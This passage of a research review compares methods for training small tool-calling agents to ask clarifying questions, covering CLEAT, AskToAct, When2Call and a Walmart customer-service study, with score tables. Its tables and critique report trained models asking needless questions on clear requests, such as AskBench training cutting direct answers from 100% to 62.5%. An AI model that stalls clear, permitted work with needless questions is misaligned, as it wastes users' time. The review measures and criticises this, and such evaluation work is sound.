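Here h is the conversation so far, z is the detail, Q is the average result after asking about it, and V is the average result after carrying on without asking. Suppose an agent produces the right profit and loss report 90% of the time if it first asks for the period, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The value of asking is then 0.6. If the user has already given the period, both figures might be 90%, and the value of asking would be 0.

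Each comparison usually takes five runs. The agent continues without asking in two, asks the question that currently looks most valuable in two, and asks a different question in the fifth, in case the system has overlooked a better one. The results train both the agent and a small separate model, the controller, which learns to predict g. In use, the controller picks the most valuable question from a list of up to six and asks it if its predicted value is above zero. Otherwise the agent continues, and it can still ask its own questions.

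During training, an agent gains more from asking questions as it learns to use the answers better, and less as it gets better at working alone. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller while the agent continued to learn, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

They trained Qwen3-4B and compared it with 14 other approaches. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Untrained | Best rival | CLEAT |
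|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Retail customer service | 20.9 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| AskBench, incomplete questions | 38.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| IN3, asks about vague tasks and only those | 65.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |

The travel result is a large improvement. In customer service, the closest of these tests to ordinary tool calling, the leads over the best rival are about the size of the variation between training runs. Choosing which questions to explore by their effect on the result also worked better than choosing them by information gain, which left the airline score at 23.3%, about the same as with no training.

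The IN3 score counts both errors, but the paper doesn't report them separately. It does report that CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of the vague tasks. Its overall accuracy of 84.0% is an average over vague and clear tasks, so its accuracy on the clear tasks must be below 84.0%. This means CLEAT asked a needless question on more than 16% of the clear tasks. The paper doesn't show whether that is more or less than before training.

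The design also does less to discourage needless questions than it seems to. It subtracts a penalty for each question only if the benchmark sets one. Without a penalty, a question that changes nothing has a true value of exactly zero, so a slight overestimate by the controller is enough to make it ask. A developer could avoid this by subtracting even a small amount for the user's time.

### New tools and larger models

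The gains seem to carry over to different tools, though they shrink. When2Call's training and test requests come from different collections, so the improvement there isn't just from memorizing particular requests. Zhang and colleagues tested AskToAct on areas left out of its training. This table gives the results for their hardest setting, in which simulated users have different personalities.

| Measure | AskToAct, familiar area | AskToAct, new areas | GPT-4o, familiar area | GPT-4o, new areas |
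|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values clarified | 79.5 | 66.9 | 85.5 | 61.3 |
| Score for correct parameters | 73.4 | 52.6 | 76.7 | 66.0 |

AskToAct did well at finding what was missing from the unfamiliar requests, but its calls got worse by more than GPT-4o's did. Still, the untrained Llama 2 scored only 3.2 for correct parameters in the new areas, so most of what AskToAct learned carried over. Huang and colleagues likewise held back two conversational games from CLEAT's training. In one, where the agent works out a hidden target by asking questions, the agent's score rose from 49.1% to 57.7%.

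Training that targets values alone may transfer less easily. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on correct calls, then used a probe to select more training examples from the models' own attempts. The share of calls with exactly the right values rose from 19.7% to 51.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 59.6% with the probe. But the probe becomes less accurate outside the area it was trained on, so each new set of tools needs its own probe. The method also assumes that every value is available and gives the model no option to ask, so a model trained only in this way would improve on complete requests without learning how to handle incomplete ones.

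These experiments don't show whether the gains extend to large models, because the models trained to ask have at most 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on AskBench's incomplete questions, and accuracy rose by 5 points for the 1.7B model, 10 for the 4B and 5 for the 8B, with no clear trend. Greater size also did not make up for a lack of training. Qwen3-14B without this training scored 70.1% on IN3, well below the trained 4B model.

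The strongest current models probably have less to gain from training. GPT-5.4 already had a decision accuracy of 82% for missing values in Liu and Han's tests, close to what fine-tuning achieved on When2Call, though the two tests are very different. These results are much more relevant to a company that wants to run a small model on its own machines.

### A test with real customers

All the conversations above used simulated users. Walmart's study, *Scaling Intent Understanding* (Nandi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), is the only one that involved real users. It describes a model that sorts customers' messages into 14 kinds of request, such as item availability or car care, and asks a question when a message could fit more than one.

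In tool-call terms, the model asks which tool the customer needs and leaves missing parameter values to something else. The researchers explicitly exclude cases like "Book a restaurant for them", where the kind of request is clear but the details aren't.

The training method is similar to the others. A large model turned clear messages into ambiguous ones, and two models then acted out the conversations as customer and assistant. In the assistant's prompt, the researchers warned of a heavy penalty for asking when the request was already clear. GPT-4o, which had played the customer, also graded the conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best 85%. This gave a combined score of 0.94, compared with 0.83 when they kept every conversation and 0.81 when they kept only the best 65%.

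A turn scores 1 if the model asks when it needs more information or decides when it has enough, and 0 otherwise, so missed questions and needless ones both lower the score. On the company's own data, fine-tuning raised the average from 0.81 to 0.86, about level with GPT-4o's 0.87. The paper doesn't report the two errors separately.

In a live comparison with Walmart's previous classifier, which assigned a category without asking questions, the new model reduced the rate of misrouted requests by 8%. Each step took longer, but the average total time to resolve a request, including the time customers spent answering questions, fell by 19%.

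The questions can't be credited with all of this, because the new model also classified clear messages slightly more accurately (99.1% against 97.3%). The paper doesn't give the number of customers, how often the model asked or how many of its questions were needless. It also doesn't specify whether the 8% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points, and Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly monitor user satisfaction. The average could be faster even if some customers who had been perfectly clear found the questions annoying.

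### What the training data leaves out

The methods differ a lot in how often they show the model a complete request:

| Method | Complete requests in the training data | Effect on complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call fine-tuning | A third of the added examples | Needless questions rose from 1.5% to 10.2% |
| AskToAct | 8% | Not reported |
| AskBench | None | Direct answers to clear tasks fell from 100% to 62.5% |
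| Walmart | About half | Not reported |

The two measured effects fit the idea that a model trained on fewer complete requests will ask more needless questions, but they come from different models and tests, so they are only suggestive. A proper experiment would train the same model several times, varying only the share of complete requests. None of these papers includes one, although it would take little more than a few extra training runs.

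Missing measurements are just as much of a problem. AskToAct, CLEAT, the Walmart system and Relign (the earlier method that trained models on GPT-4o's judgments) may each have reduced both invented values and needless questions, but their papers don't report how often the models asked questions when requests were complete, before and after training. When2Call gives these counts in an appendix, and they show that one error fell sharply while the other rose.
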